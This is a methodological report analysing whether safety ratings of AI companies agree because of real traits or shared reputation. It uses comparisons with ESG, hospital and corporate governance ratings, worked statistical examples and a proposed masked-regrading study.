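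The split among scope, measurement and weight depends on how the researchers group the indicators. If they grouped only identical indicators together, all the divergence would count as scope. An alternative set of categories raised measurement's share to 60 per cent, and a different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. The small role of weight is more robust. When estimating the weights, the researchers scored missing data as zero, which treats non-disclosure as poor performance, much as some ratings of AI companies do.

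### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence followed a pattern in which a firm that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in others. Berg and colleagues call this a rater effect, or halo effect, and measured it by adding information to a regression on the category scores.

| Information in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Firm | 22% |
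| Firm, and which agency scored it | 38% |
| Firm, and its category | 47% |
| All of these | 62% |

The last step, from 47 to 62 per cent, is the rater effect. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts may specialise in firms, so one analyst's opinion of a firm affects many of its scores. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers specialise in domains instead, which should weaken this halo effect.

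The same figures give rough values for the three correlations in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, with categories as traits and agencies as methods. This conversion is original to this report and assumes that every firm has 60 scores, one from each of the six agencies in each of the ten categories they all cover. A regression with many terms also fits noise, so each share has to be divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of separate values the regression estimates for it.

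| Source of difference | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square (share × 60 / degrees of freedom) | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.22 | 1 | 13.20 | (13.20 − 1.67 − 1.80 + 0.51) / 60 = 0.17 |
| Firm and category | 0.25 | 9 | 1.67 | (1.67 − 0.51) / 6 = 0.19 |
| Firm and agency | 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 | (1.80 − 0.51) / 10 = 0.13 |
| Remainder | 0.38 | 45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Scores from different categories and different agencies share only the firm, so N = 0.17. Sharing a category adds 0.19, so the validity is V = 0.36, close to the published averages for water and energy. Sharing an agency adds 0.13, so S = 0.30.

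On average, the ESG agencies pass Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, because V is larger than S and S is larger than N, but their agreement is low. They hardly agree on which firms are good in general, and each has its own halo. The small matrix for AI Lab Watch and the Index had much higher values (0.89, 0.76 and 0.77) but less separation between them. These two ratings agree strongly on which companies are good in general, and neither shows a halo of its own, though they may share one.

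### Four ratings of American hospitals

*National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion* (Austin, Jha, Romano and colleagues, 2015) compared hospital ratings from U.S. News & World Report, HealthGrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 844 hospitals were high performers on at least one rating, but only 85 were high performers on two, 3 on three, and none on all four. No hospital was a low performer on all three of the ratings that identify poor performers.

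Part of this disagreement is an artefact of the systems rating different sets of hospitals. According to The Hospitalist, 83 hospitals were rated by all four systems. A hospital that Consumer Reports never assessed cannot be one of its high performers, so the small overlap among the 844 understates how well the systems agree on the hospitals they share. Still, none of the 83 was a high performer in all four systems.

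In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015), Austin says some of the disagreement arose because each system had different aims, measured a different construct and weighted its measures differently. Some systems check whether hospitals follow recommended safety practices, while others use reputation surveys or patients' reports of their care.

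The four systems also favoured different kinds of hospital. U.S. News favoured major teaching hospitals, Consumer Reports small ones and those in the Midwest, and Leapfrog private ones. If these preferences are distortions, they differ between systems (a low f in the earlier notation), so the few hospitals that did well on several systems probably have something real in common. Agreement among document-based ratings of AI companies is less informative because these ratings tend to favour the same companies, those that publish a lot about safety.

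### Taking the money out of Fortune's ratings

Every year *Fortune* magazine publishes survey ratings of how much people admire America's largest corporations. The overall rating averages a company's scores in eight areas. Respondents could agree closely because they have all seen the same profits, even if they know little about the company's management or products. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, showed that earlier financial results heavily influence the ratings, and argued that researchers must remove this influence before using the ratings to measure anything else.

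They regress the ratings on financial results and keep the part of each rating that the results do not predict. An invented example with five companies and one financial measure shows the steps.

| Company | Past return | Rating | Rating predicted from return | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5.0 | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 4% | 6.5 | 5.9 | +0.6 |
| C | 6% | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 8% | 7.5 | 6.9 | +0.6 |
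| E | 10% | 7.0 | 7.4 | −0.4 |

The first step is to fit a line that predicts a company's rating from its return. The average return is 6 and the average rating is 6.4. Multiplying each company's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 10. The squared deviations of the returns add up to 40, so the slope is 10/40 = 0.25, which means an extra percentage point of return goes with an admiration rating 0.25 points higher. The line, 4.9 + 0.25 × return, gives a predicted rating for each company, and subtracting this from the actual rating leaves the residual.

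The line explains 68 per cent of the variance in these ratings. Company E, which ranked second in the original order, is less admired than its profits would predict, and its residual is no better than that of company A, which ranked last. The method guarantees that the residuals have zero correlation with past returns, but other evidence is needed to tell whether they measure anything. Some scholars drew the harsher conclusion that *Fortune's* ratings add little to what the financial accounts already show.

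Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives an example of how opinions of a company follow its results. In February 2005 Dell headed *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies. Two years later its performance was slumping, its chief executive had left, and commentators were describing the company as complacent and arrogant. Dell's culture had probably not changed as much as the descriptions of it.

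But the regression can remove too much. Good managers may earn both the profits and the admiration, and the regression then treats part of their real quality as halo. Using earlier financial results does not avoid this, since a well-managed company was probably well managed the year before. The partial correlations calculated earlier for ratings of AI companies have the same weakness, because a partial correlation is the correlation between two sets of residuals.

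For AI companies, revenue or model capability might serve as the counterpart of past profits. If the safety ratings still agreed after controlling for both with a regression, neither wealth nor technical success could be the main reason they agree.

### Do ratings forecast anything?

Ratings can agree without predicting anything. Commercial corporate governance raters score how well companies' boards and rules protect shareholders, and investors would expect a low score to predict trouble. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested this in *Rating the Ratings*. According to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008), they compared ratings that four firms issued in 2005 with what happened to the rated companies through 2007.

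Corporate governance ratings from four raters did not predict governance-related outcomes precisely or strongly enough to support the raters' claims. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings*, Larcker says the correlations that the team did find were very small and "did not appear to be useful". *Rating the Ratings* also found little or no relation between the ratings from one of the four, RiskMetrics, and the voting advice it gives shareholders.

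Results for social responsibility ratings are mixed. *Imitate or Differentiate* found that the ratings had low correlations with each other and that firms with high ratings were as likely as firms with low ones to be involved in later scandals. *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) found that KLD's "concern" ratings summarised firms' past environmental performance fairly well. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores still contain some signal despite their disagreement, especially about stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would entrench an imperfect measure that firms could learn to manipulate.

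A rating that summarises the past well could still help a regulator see which AI companies have kept their promises. But someone judging which company will behave well in its next crisis needs evidence that the rating predicts later outcomes, the kind of evidence Daines and colleagues looked for.

### Splitting one disagreement about AI companies

The December 2025 edition of the Index and SaferAI's study allow a small test of splitting disagreement between ratings into scope, measurement and weight. Both score safety frameworks. The Index also scores five other domains, which can count as a difference in scope, although SaferAI's criteria for risk culture overlap a little with the Index's governance domain.

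The table puts the ratings on a common scale for the five companies in both sets. Each value is a company's score minus the average for that rating, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average. The frameworks column has only two values because the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade and Meta and xAI a lower one. The calculations were done for this report.

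| Company | Index overall | Index, frameworks only | SaferAI | Scope (overall − frameworks) | Measurement (frameworks − SaferAI) | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.28 | 0.82 | 1.26 | 0.47 | −0.44 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.12 | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.34 | 0.82 | −0.66 | −0.47 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| xAI | −1.11 | −1.22 | −1.20 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
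| Meta | −1.22 | −1.22 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Each part's share of the disagreement is the sum, over all companies, of that part times the whole gap, divided by the sum of the squared gaps, which is 1.67. The products add up to 2.08 for measurement and −0.41 for scope, so measurement accounts for 124 per cent of the disagreement and scope for −24 per cent. The negative share means that the extra domains brought the two ratings closer together. Berg and colleagues also found negative shares for weight in several pairs that involve MSCI.

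Most of the disagreement comes from Google DeepMind, whose framework the panel gave the same grade as the two leaders'. Since the Index draws on SaferAI's evidence for frameworks, the two ratings would be expected to show little measurement divergence, as KLD and MSCI did with similar data. The panel may have read the evidence differently, or its letter grades may have been too coarse to show a difference.

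The table has no separate column for weights because the panel's weights are unknown, so the measurement column includes any differences in weighting. SaferAI's ratings allow a partial check of how much weights matter. If risk treatment counted double among SaferAI's four dimensions, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta by roughly half a point. This swap alone would raise the rank correlation with the Index from 0.70 to 0.90. With so few companies, weights can affect the ranking while explaining little of the distance between the ratings.

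### Where the comparison with other industries fails

The other studies covered far more organisations. Berg and colleagues estimated dozens of weights for each agency from 924 firms, which would be impossible with the eight companies in the December 2025 edition of the Index or the nine in the 2026 edition. The split above was possible only because one of the two ratings covers a single domain of the other. A regression like Brown and Perry's would be feasible with one predictor, but there are too few companies to include revenue, size and model capability together.

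Ratings also correlate more strongly when the companies differ more widely, even if the raters are no better. The ESG sample of 924 firms excluded many weaker ones, since every agency's average rating was higher in the sample than among all the firms it covered. The AI ratings include both companies with long safety policies and companies that publish almost nothing. Suppose that two ESG ratings correlate at 0.54 because 54 per cent of their variance is common and 46 per cent is not. If the firms differed 1.6 times as widely in the common part, its variance would grow to 0.54 × 1.6² = 1.38, and the correlation would be 1.38 / (1.38 + 0.46) = 0.75. Raters no more accurate than the ESG agencies could therefore produce the average agreement found among ratings of AI companies.

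ESG reporting is largely voluntary, so ESG agencies and the raters of AI companies have a similar problem with disclosure. AI safety ratings differ more from credit ratings and from Brown and Perry's study, which could draw on the financial accounts of large corporations. The accounts of Alphabet and Alibaba would be a poor guide to Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, which are only parts of those companies.

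## Statistical estimates from few companies, and a study that could decide

The statistical models that psychologists developed after 1959 mostly need hundreds of cases, so they are of little use for the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*. But some questions about the ratings depend on the number of reviewers or employees, and a study could recruit plenty of those. (The calculations below are this report's own unless they come from a named source.)

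### What a correlation from nine companies is worth

The Index's grades for current harms correlate at 0.72 on average with its grades for the other five domains. Fisher's formula, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), converts a single correlation of that size to z = 0.91, which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.41 for nine companies. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be very weak or very strong.

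| Number of companies | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.44 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.41 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.65 to 0.78 |

These nine companies are arguably not a sample from a larger population, since few others develop frontier models. A permutation test avoids this problem because it assumes no larger population. It counts how many of the possible orders of the companies agree at least as well as the observed one. The earlier figure of 12 per cent for the Index and SaferAI's study came from such a test. With five companies, the coefficient would have to be at least 0.90 for the figure to fall below 5 per cent (5 of 120 orders).

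### Two groups of companies

A permutation test can still mislead when the companies fall into two groups, as they do in the Index. Suppose two ratings agree only on which three companies lead, and the order within each group is random. The squared deviations of the nine ranks from their average add up to 60, and 40.5 of that lies between the groups, so the rank correlation would still average 40.5/60 = 0.68. Pearson's coefficient would be higher, because 85 per cent of the variance in the July 2026 overall scores lies between the two groups.

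A stricter version of the test shuffles companies only within their group. The table shows the results of both versions for two of the correlations calculated earlier, using the 2025 grades. The lower group is Meta and xAI, plus DeepSeek in the first row.

| Ratings compared with the Index | Rank correlation | Average if only the groups agree | Chance, shuffling all companies | Chance, shuffling within groups |
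|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch (6 companies) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 12/720 = 0.02 | 9/36 = 0.25 |
| SaferAI (5 companies) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 14/120 = 0.12 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Most of the agreement with AI Lab Watch, which looks convincing in the ordinary test, comes from the division of the companies into two groups. Two unrelated ratings of nine companies would pick the same top three only once in 84 times, so the division is probably not due to chance. But it is a single observation, and culture, money and reputation could each explain it. The stricter test has little power because it compares only 12 possible orders of five companies, so even perfect agreement would give a p-value of 0.08.

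Another permutation test, by Hubert and Baker, uses a whole matrix and shuffles the labels on the measures instead of the companies, as Schmitt and Stults explain in *Methodology Review*. If the labels mean nothing, two measures of the same trait should correlate no better than any other two. The small matrix for AI Lab Watch and the Index has six measures, which can form three pairs in 15 ways. Pairing them by trait gives an average correlation of 0.89, the highest of the 15, compared with 0.79 over the whole matrix. This is slight evidence that the two raters distinguish between traits. However, 1 in 15 is the lowest probability that a matrix of this size can give, and with the panel's July 2026 grades one of the mismatched pairings has a higher average than pairing by trait.

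### Factor models after 1959

Around 1970, researchers began to replace Campbell and Fiske's criteria with confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst specifies hidden variables, called factors, and a program searches for the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. The most general version has one factor for each trait and one for each method. Trait factors can correlate with each other, and so can method factors.

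For three traits and three methods, Schmitt and Stults count 42 unknowns in the general model if traits may also correlate with methods: nine trait loadings, nine method loadings, nine error variances and 15 correlations among the six factors. The matrix has only 45 numbers from which to estimate them, which leaves three to check whether the model fits.

The model often fails. Sometimes several sets of values fit equally well, as in the earlier example where the trait share could be anywhere between 15 and 70 per cent. Sometimes the program never reaches an answer, or gives an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tried the general model on 255 matrices built from real data and 180 from simulated data. It gave proper solutions for only 24 per cent of the real matrices and 22 per cent of the simulated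 ones.

The rival correlated-uniqueness model gave proper solutions for 99 and 96 per cent. It has no method factors and instead allows the errors of measures that share a method to correlate. This assumes that the distortions of different methods are unrelated (f = 0 in the earlier notation), which is the point in dispute for AI companies. In the worked example with a validity of 0.70, the model would put the trait share at 70 per cent, although the example set it at 30 per cent. An earlier paper by Marsh, also called *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, found that the alternative versions he tried tended to hide the signs of ill-defined solutions without fixing the problem.

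*A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (Eid, 2000) proposed leaving out one method factor. The analyst chooses one method as the standard and defines the trait as whatever that method measures, apart from random error. The other methods get factors for the part of their scores that the standard method doesn't predict. This version has a unique solution in some cases where other versions do not.

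Nussbeck, Eid and Lischetzke, in *Analysing multitrait–multimethod data with structural equation models for ordinal variables*, applied it to ratings of 474 students' usual mood, made by each student and two acquaintances. Self-ratings were the standard. For one question, an acquaintance's answer had a loading of 0.29 on the trait and 0.84 on the method, so the trait accounted for only 11 per cent of the answer's error-free variance (0.29² / (0.29² + 0.84²)).

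Those 11 per cent might mean that acquaintances judge mood badly, or that people judge themselves badly. The model can't be used to decide between these explanations, because the analyst chooses beforehand which ratings are the standard. If the Index's panel were the standard for AI companies, any reputation effect in its grades would count as part of the trait. If a staff survey were the standard, the same effect would count as method. That seems more reasonable, but the analyst would have to defend the choice with other evidence. Researchers also disagree about how well this version of the model estimates relations with outside variables. For AI companies, these might be later incidents. *Data-Generating Mechanisms Versus Constructively-Defined Latent Variables in Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis*, by Geiser, Koch and Eid, comments on a simulation study that found some of those estimates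 biased.

In the simulations by Nussbeck and colleagues, models with two to four questions per measure needed at least 250 people, and the most complex model needed 1,000. Nine companies would be too few for any of these models, including one that always converged, because with nine cases a regression on eight other measures fits any measure perfectly, even if all of them are random numbers.

Different analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same matrix. Schmitt and Stults describe two analyses of Campbell and Fiske's data on trainee psychologists. Jöreskog kept all five traits, while Boruch and Wolins added a general factor and could distinguish only four. Schmitt and Stults conclude that methods of analysis mostly agree when a matrix clearly passes or clearly fails the 1959 criteria, and disagree in between. The ratings of AI companies probably fall in between.

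### Marsh and colleagues return to the criteria

Marsh and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not trying to separate trait factors from method factors. They first estimate one factor for each combination of trait and method, using several questions per combination. The correlations between these factors are free of random error, and they say that such models rarely fail to converge. They then average the correlations of each type and test whether the averages differ, which turns Campbell and Fiske's rules into significance tests.

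They tried it on eighth-grade students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits were achievement and four kinds of motivation, and five school subjects took the place of methods. On average, measures of the same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43, which was 0.28 higher than for pairs that shared neither trait nor subject but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. For mathematics, this last difference was zero. With 18,047 students, the standard errors were 0.005 or less, so even the average difference of 0.04 was clearly above zero.

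The paper recommends more than 200 cases and at least three questions per factor. There are too few AI companies to provide that many cases, but raters could score each company on enough questions. The Index has between four and ten indicators in each domain. If the Future of Life Institute published a score for each indicator, outsiders could estimate how consistent each domain grade is. Those estimates could be used to correct only for random error, not for mistakes in the evidence sheets.

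### Substitutes for large samples

Generalizability theory divides the differences among scores by source, and it needs only simple averages of correlations. Schmitt and Stults illustrate the arithmetic with a study in which five raters judged people's performance on four dimensions. Different raters' scores on different dimensions correlated at 0.29 on average. Scores from the same rater on different dimensions correlated at 0.52, and scores for the same dimension from different raters at 0.42. The shares of variance are therefore:

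- general differences between the people: 0.29
- halo of individual raters: 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23
- specific dimensions: 0.42 − 0.29 = 0.13
- everything else: 1 − 0.29 − 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.35

For the Index, companies would replace the people, reviewers the raters, and domains the dimensions. The shares then give the reliability of an overall score for any number of reviewers. If every reviewer grades every domain, the reliability is the company share divided by the sum of itself and the other shares, after dividing each of those by the number of domains, reviewers or grades it is averaged over. With the figures above, the reliability for seven reviewers and six domains is 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.13/6 + 0.23/7 + 0.35/42) = 0.82. With the same six domains, it would be 0.48 for one reviewer and 0.92 for a hundred.

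The last figure is encouraging, but it also calls for caution. Adding reviewers cancels out their individual halos, but an opinion they all share stays in the company share and makes the score look more reliable than it is.

Nine companies are too few to estimate the company share well. The variance between companies has eight degrees of freedom, so if the scores are normally distributed, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.46 to 3.7 times the estimate. With seven reviewers, the variance from individual halo has 8 × 6 = 48 degrees of freedom, and its interval runs from 0.70 to 1.56 times the estimate. The panel could therefore measure individual halo fairly accurately, but not how much companies differ in general. At present not every reviewer grades every domain, which would make the halo estimate less precise.

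Using several editions of the Index adds little information, because a company's scores hardly change from one edition to the next. Seven companies appear in all three editions, which makes 21 scores. If scores from any two editions correlate at 0.96, as the last two did, the 21 scores carry about as much information as 21 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 7.2 independent ones. Changes between editions are more useful, because wealth and long-standing reputation cancel out. If Meta's grades rise after it publishes a new framework, for example, a staff survey in both years could show whether anything changed inside the company. But small changes are mostly noise, so only large ones such as Meta's or xAI's would be worth studying.

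Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, which is what the analyst thought likely beforehand. They can produce an estimate from any number of companies, but the estimate may come mostly from the prior. The table uses the Pearson correlation of 0.83 between the Index and SaferAI over five companies, and assumes a normal prior on Fisher's z.

| Prior | Range before the data | Estimate after the data | Range after the data |
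|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no opinion | −0.96 to 0.96 | 0.66 | −0.33 to 0.96 |
| The ratings are probably unrelated | −0.53 to 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.35 to 0.62 |
| They resemble ESG ratings, which correlate at 0.54 | 0.02 to 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.84 |

The third prior seems the most sensible because it draws on a similar kind of rating. A reader who prefers the second can still see where the disagreement lies. But no prior helps with the division between trait and method when the same matrix fits many divisions equally well. The data then cannot change the analyst's opinion about culture and reputation, whether there are nine companies or 9,000. Koch, Schultze and colleagues, in *A Cross-Classified CFA-MTMM Model for Structurally Different and Nonindependent Interchangeable Methods*, present a Bayesian model for raters who are not independent, as may be true of members of one panel, but it cannot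 supply the missing information either.

### Sixteen measures of each company

Better data would help more than better statistical models. A study could separate the explanations by scoring every company on three safety traits and a marker trait, using four methods that differ as much as possible. The table shows one way to fill the 16 cells.

| Method | Reporting culture | Risk assessment | Transparency | Product quality (marker) |
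|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Grade for how safely staff can raise concerns | Grade for testing before release | Grade for openness about problems | Grade for the company's main app |
| Blind-coded documents | Promises to protect staff who object | Dangers the company says it tests for | Facts disclosed from a fixed list | Clarity of the user manuals |
| Anonymous staff survey | Whether a colleague's concern has delayed a release | Whether teams finished the planned tests before the last launch | Whether outsiders heard about problems that staff knew of | Whether staff would choose the product over a rival's |
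| Behavioural audit | Time the company takes to answer a concern that auditors have planted | Share of published test results that auditors can reproduce | Replies to requests for information the company has promised | How well ordinary users complete tasks with the brand hidden |

The 16 measures give 120 correlations. In 24 of them, the two measures share a trait but not a method (V), in 24 they share a method but not a trait (S), and in 72 they share neither (N). Averaging within each type removes some of the noise in individual measures, but all 120 come from the same few companies.

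The audit column of the table helps with the earlier problem that a rich or careful company may deserve its good marker score. Tests by users who don't know the brand provide a check on the panel's product grades. If the panel's grade for an app follows the company's safety reputation more closely than it follows the user tests, the reviewers are showing a halo effect.

If answers to the staff survey vary as they did at the nuclear plants, 100 respondents per company would give an average with a reliability of about 0.85. At the nuclear survey's response rate of 48 per cent, getting 100 respondents would mean inviting about 210 people at each company. To reassure staff who don't want to harm their employer, researchers could publish only the average correlations and no company scores.

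The audits are harder to arrange because planting a concern requires management's consent, and only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's last questionnaire. If the weakest companies refuse, the study would compare only the stronger ones, and that alone would probably lower the correlations. Researchers should record who refused and report the results from the survey and the documents for all nine.

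The panel's reviewers should all grade every domain for every company, and the organisers should release the individual grades under code numbers. They could also ask each reviewer for a general opinion of each company before sending out the evidence. Researchers could then remove that opinion statistically, with the usual risk of also removing some real differences between companies. In a study by Holzbach that Schmitt and Stults describe, statistically removing supervisors' overall ratings of their staff reduced the average correlation among specific ratings from 0.62 to 0.12.

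### Regrading without names

The organisers could test the effect of reputation directly by recruiting new reviewers and giving them all the same evidence, with company names shown to some and hidden from others at random. If they only compared new masked grades with the old panel's grades, they could not separate the effect of names from differences between reviewers.

In July 2026 the three leaders scored 1.56 points above the average of the other six companies. If the reviewers' opinion of the companies produces part of that gap, the gap should shrink on the masked sheets. Removing the names should also lower the correlations among the domains, which averaged 0.92 (excluding current harms) on the named sheets.

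Here the sample consists of reviewers, so nine companies are enough. Suppose that individual reviewers' grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, and that their errors on different companies are unrelated. Each reviewer's estimate of the gap then has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(1/3 + 1/6) = 0.49. With 20 reviewers on each kind of sheet, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 0.49 × √(2/20) = 0.16. A gap that shrank by a third, or 0.52 points, would be easy to detect. The 0.7 is a guess, but it could be calculated from the released individual grades.

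Experts will recognise some companies anyway. Anyone who read the news will recognise xAI from a sheet that mentions 3 million sexualised images in two weeks, and a reviewer who knows the frameworks may recognise Anthropic's by its wording. The organisers can replace the names of products, policies and people, give approximate dates, and paraphrase distinctive passages. But the more they remove, the less evidence remains to grade. Reviewers could probably still grade safety frameworks and risk assessment fairly well, but they could not do the same for current harms and governance, because those grades depend on well-known scandals and unusual legal structures.

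The organisers could improve the design by showing each reviewer only one indicator per company, which would make the companies harder to recognise and stop a reviewer's impression of a company from spreading between domains. They could also recruit people who assess risk management in aviation or nuclear power. These reviewers know what a good procedure looks like and may have no opinion about Z.ai or Mistral, but they would miss some points that an AI specialist would notice.

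After grading, every reviewer should guess which company each sheet described. Random guesses would be right one time in nine. If reviewers do much better than that, the experiment understates the effect of reputation, because they could identify the companies on many of the masked sheets. A smaller gap on the masked sheets would still be good evidence of a reputation effect, but an unchanged gap would be little evidence against one.

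Even a clear effect of showing company names would not prove that the reviewers were biased, because someone who sees the name OpenAI may remember relevant facts that the sheet left out. If named grades match the staff survey and the audits better than masked grades do, the reputation contains real information about the companies, and hiding the names makes the ratings worse.

### Predictions to write down beforehand

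Different analyses of one matrix can support different conclusions, so the researchers should publish their predictions and method of analysis before they collect the data. The main predictions might look like this.

| Comparison | Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' gap on named and masked sheets | Shrinks by a third or more | Shared reputation |
| Panel's grades for products | Follow its safety grades more closely than the brand-hidden user tests | Shared reputation |
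| Staff survey and audits against the panel and the documents, on the same safety trait | Rank the companies differently, although the panel and the documents agree | Shared documents, or reputation if the masked gap also shrinks |
| Companies whose promises and conduct differ | Panel's grades follow the promises | Shared documents |
| The three safety traits, using only the survey and the audits | Rank the companies alike | One safety culture, or a common cause such as money |
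| The same three traits | Rank the companies differently, though survey and audits agree on each one | Distinct traits |

Answers for the first two rows can be fairly firm because their precision depends on how many reviewers and users take part, but answers for the last two can only be rough because their precision depends on the number of companies. For example, if a validity fell from 0.70 to 0.35 when the survey replaced the document coding, the difference in Fisher's z would be 0.50, but its standard error would be √(2/6) = 0.58 for two independent correlations from nine companies. Only a very consistent pattern across the survey and the audits would distinguish one culture from several distinct traits.

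Researchers could also state in advance how much each result should change their minds, by writing down how likely it is under each explanation. Suppose they start by giving each of the four explanations a probability of 25 per cent. They think the gap has a 70 per cent chance of shrinking by a third if reputation is responsible, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. If reviewers recognise most of the companies, the 70 per cent drops to 30. These invented numbers give the following probabilities for the reputation explanation.

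| Result | Reviewers rarely recognise the companies | Reviewers recognise most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks by a third or more | 82% | 67% |
| Gap does not shrink by that much | 10% | 20% |

For example, the calculation in the first cell is 0.70 / (0.70 + 3 × 0.05) = 0.82. A failed attempt at masking therefore weakens the evidence more when the gap stays the same, because the probability moves only from 25 to 20 per cent.

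The Future of Life Institute could run the regrading with the evidence sheets it already has. The staff survey and the audits would take longer, because the survey requires the employees' trust and the audits require the companies' permission.
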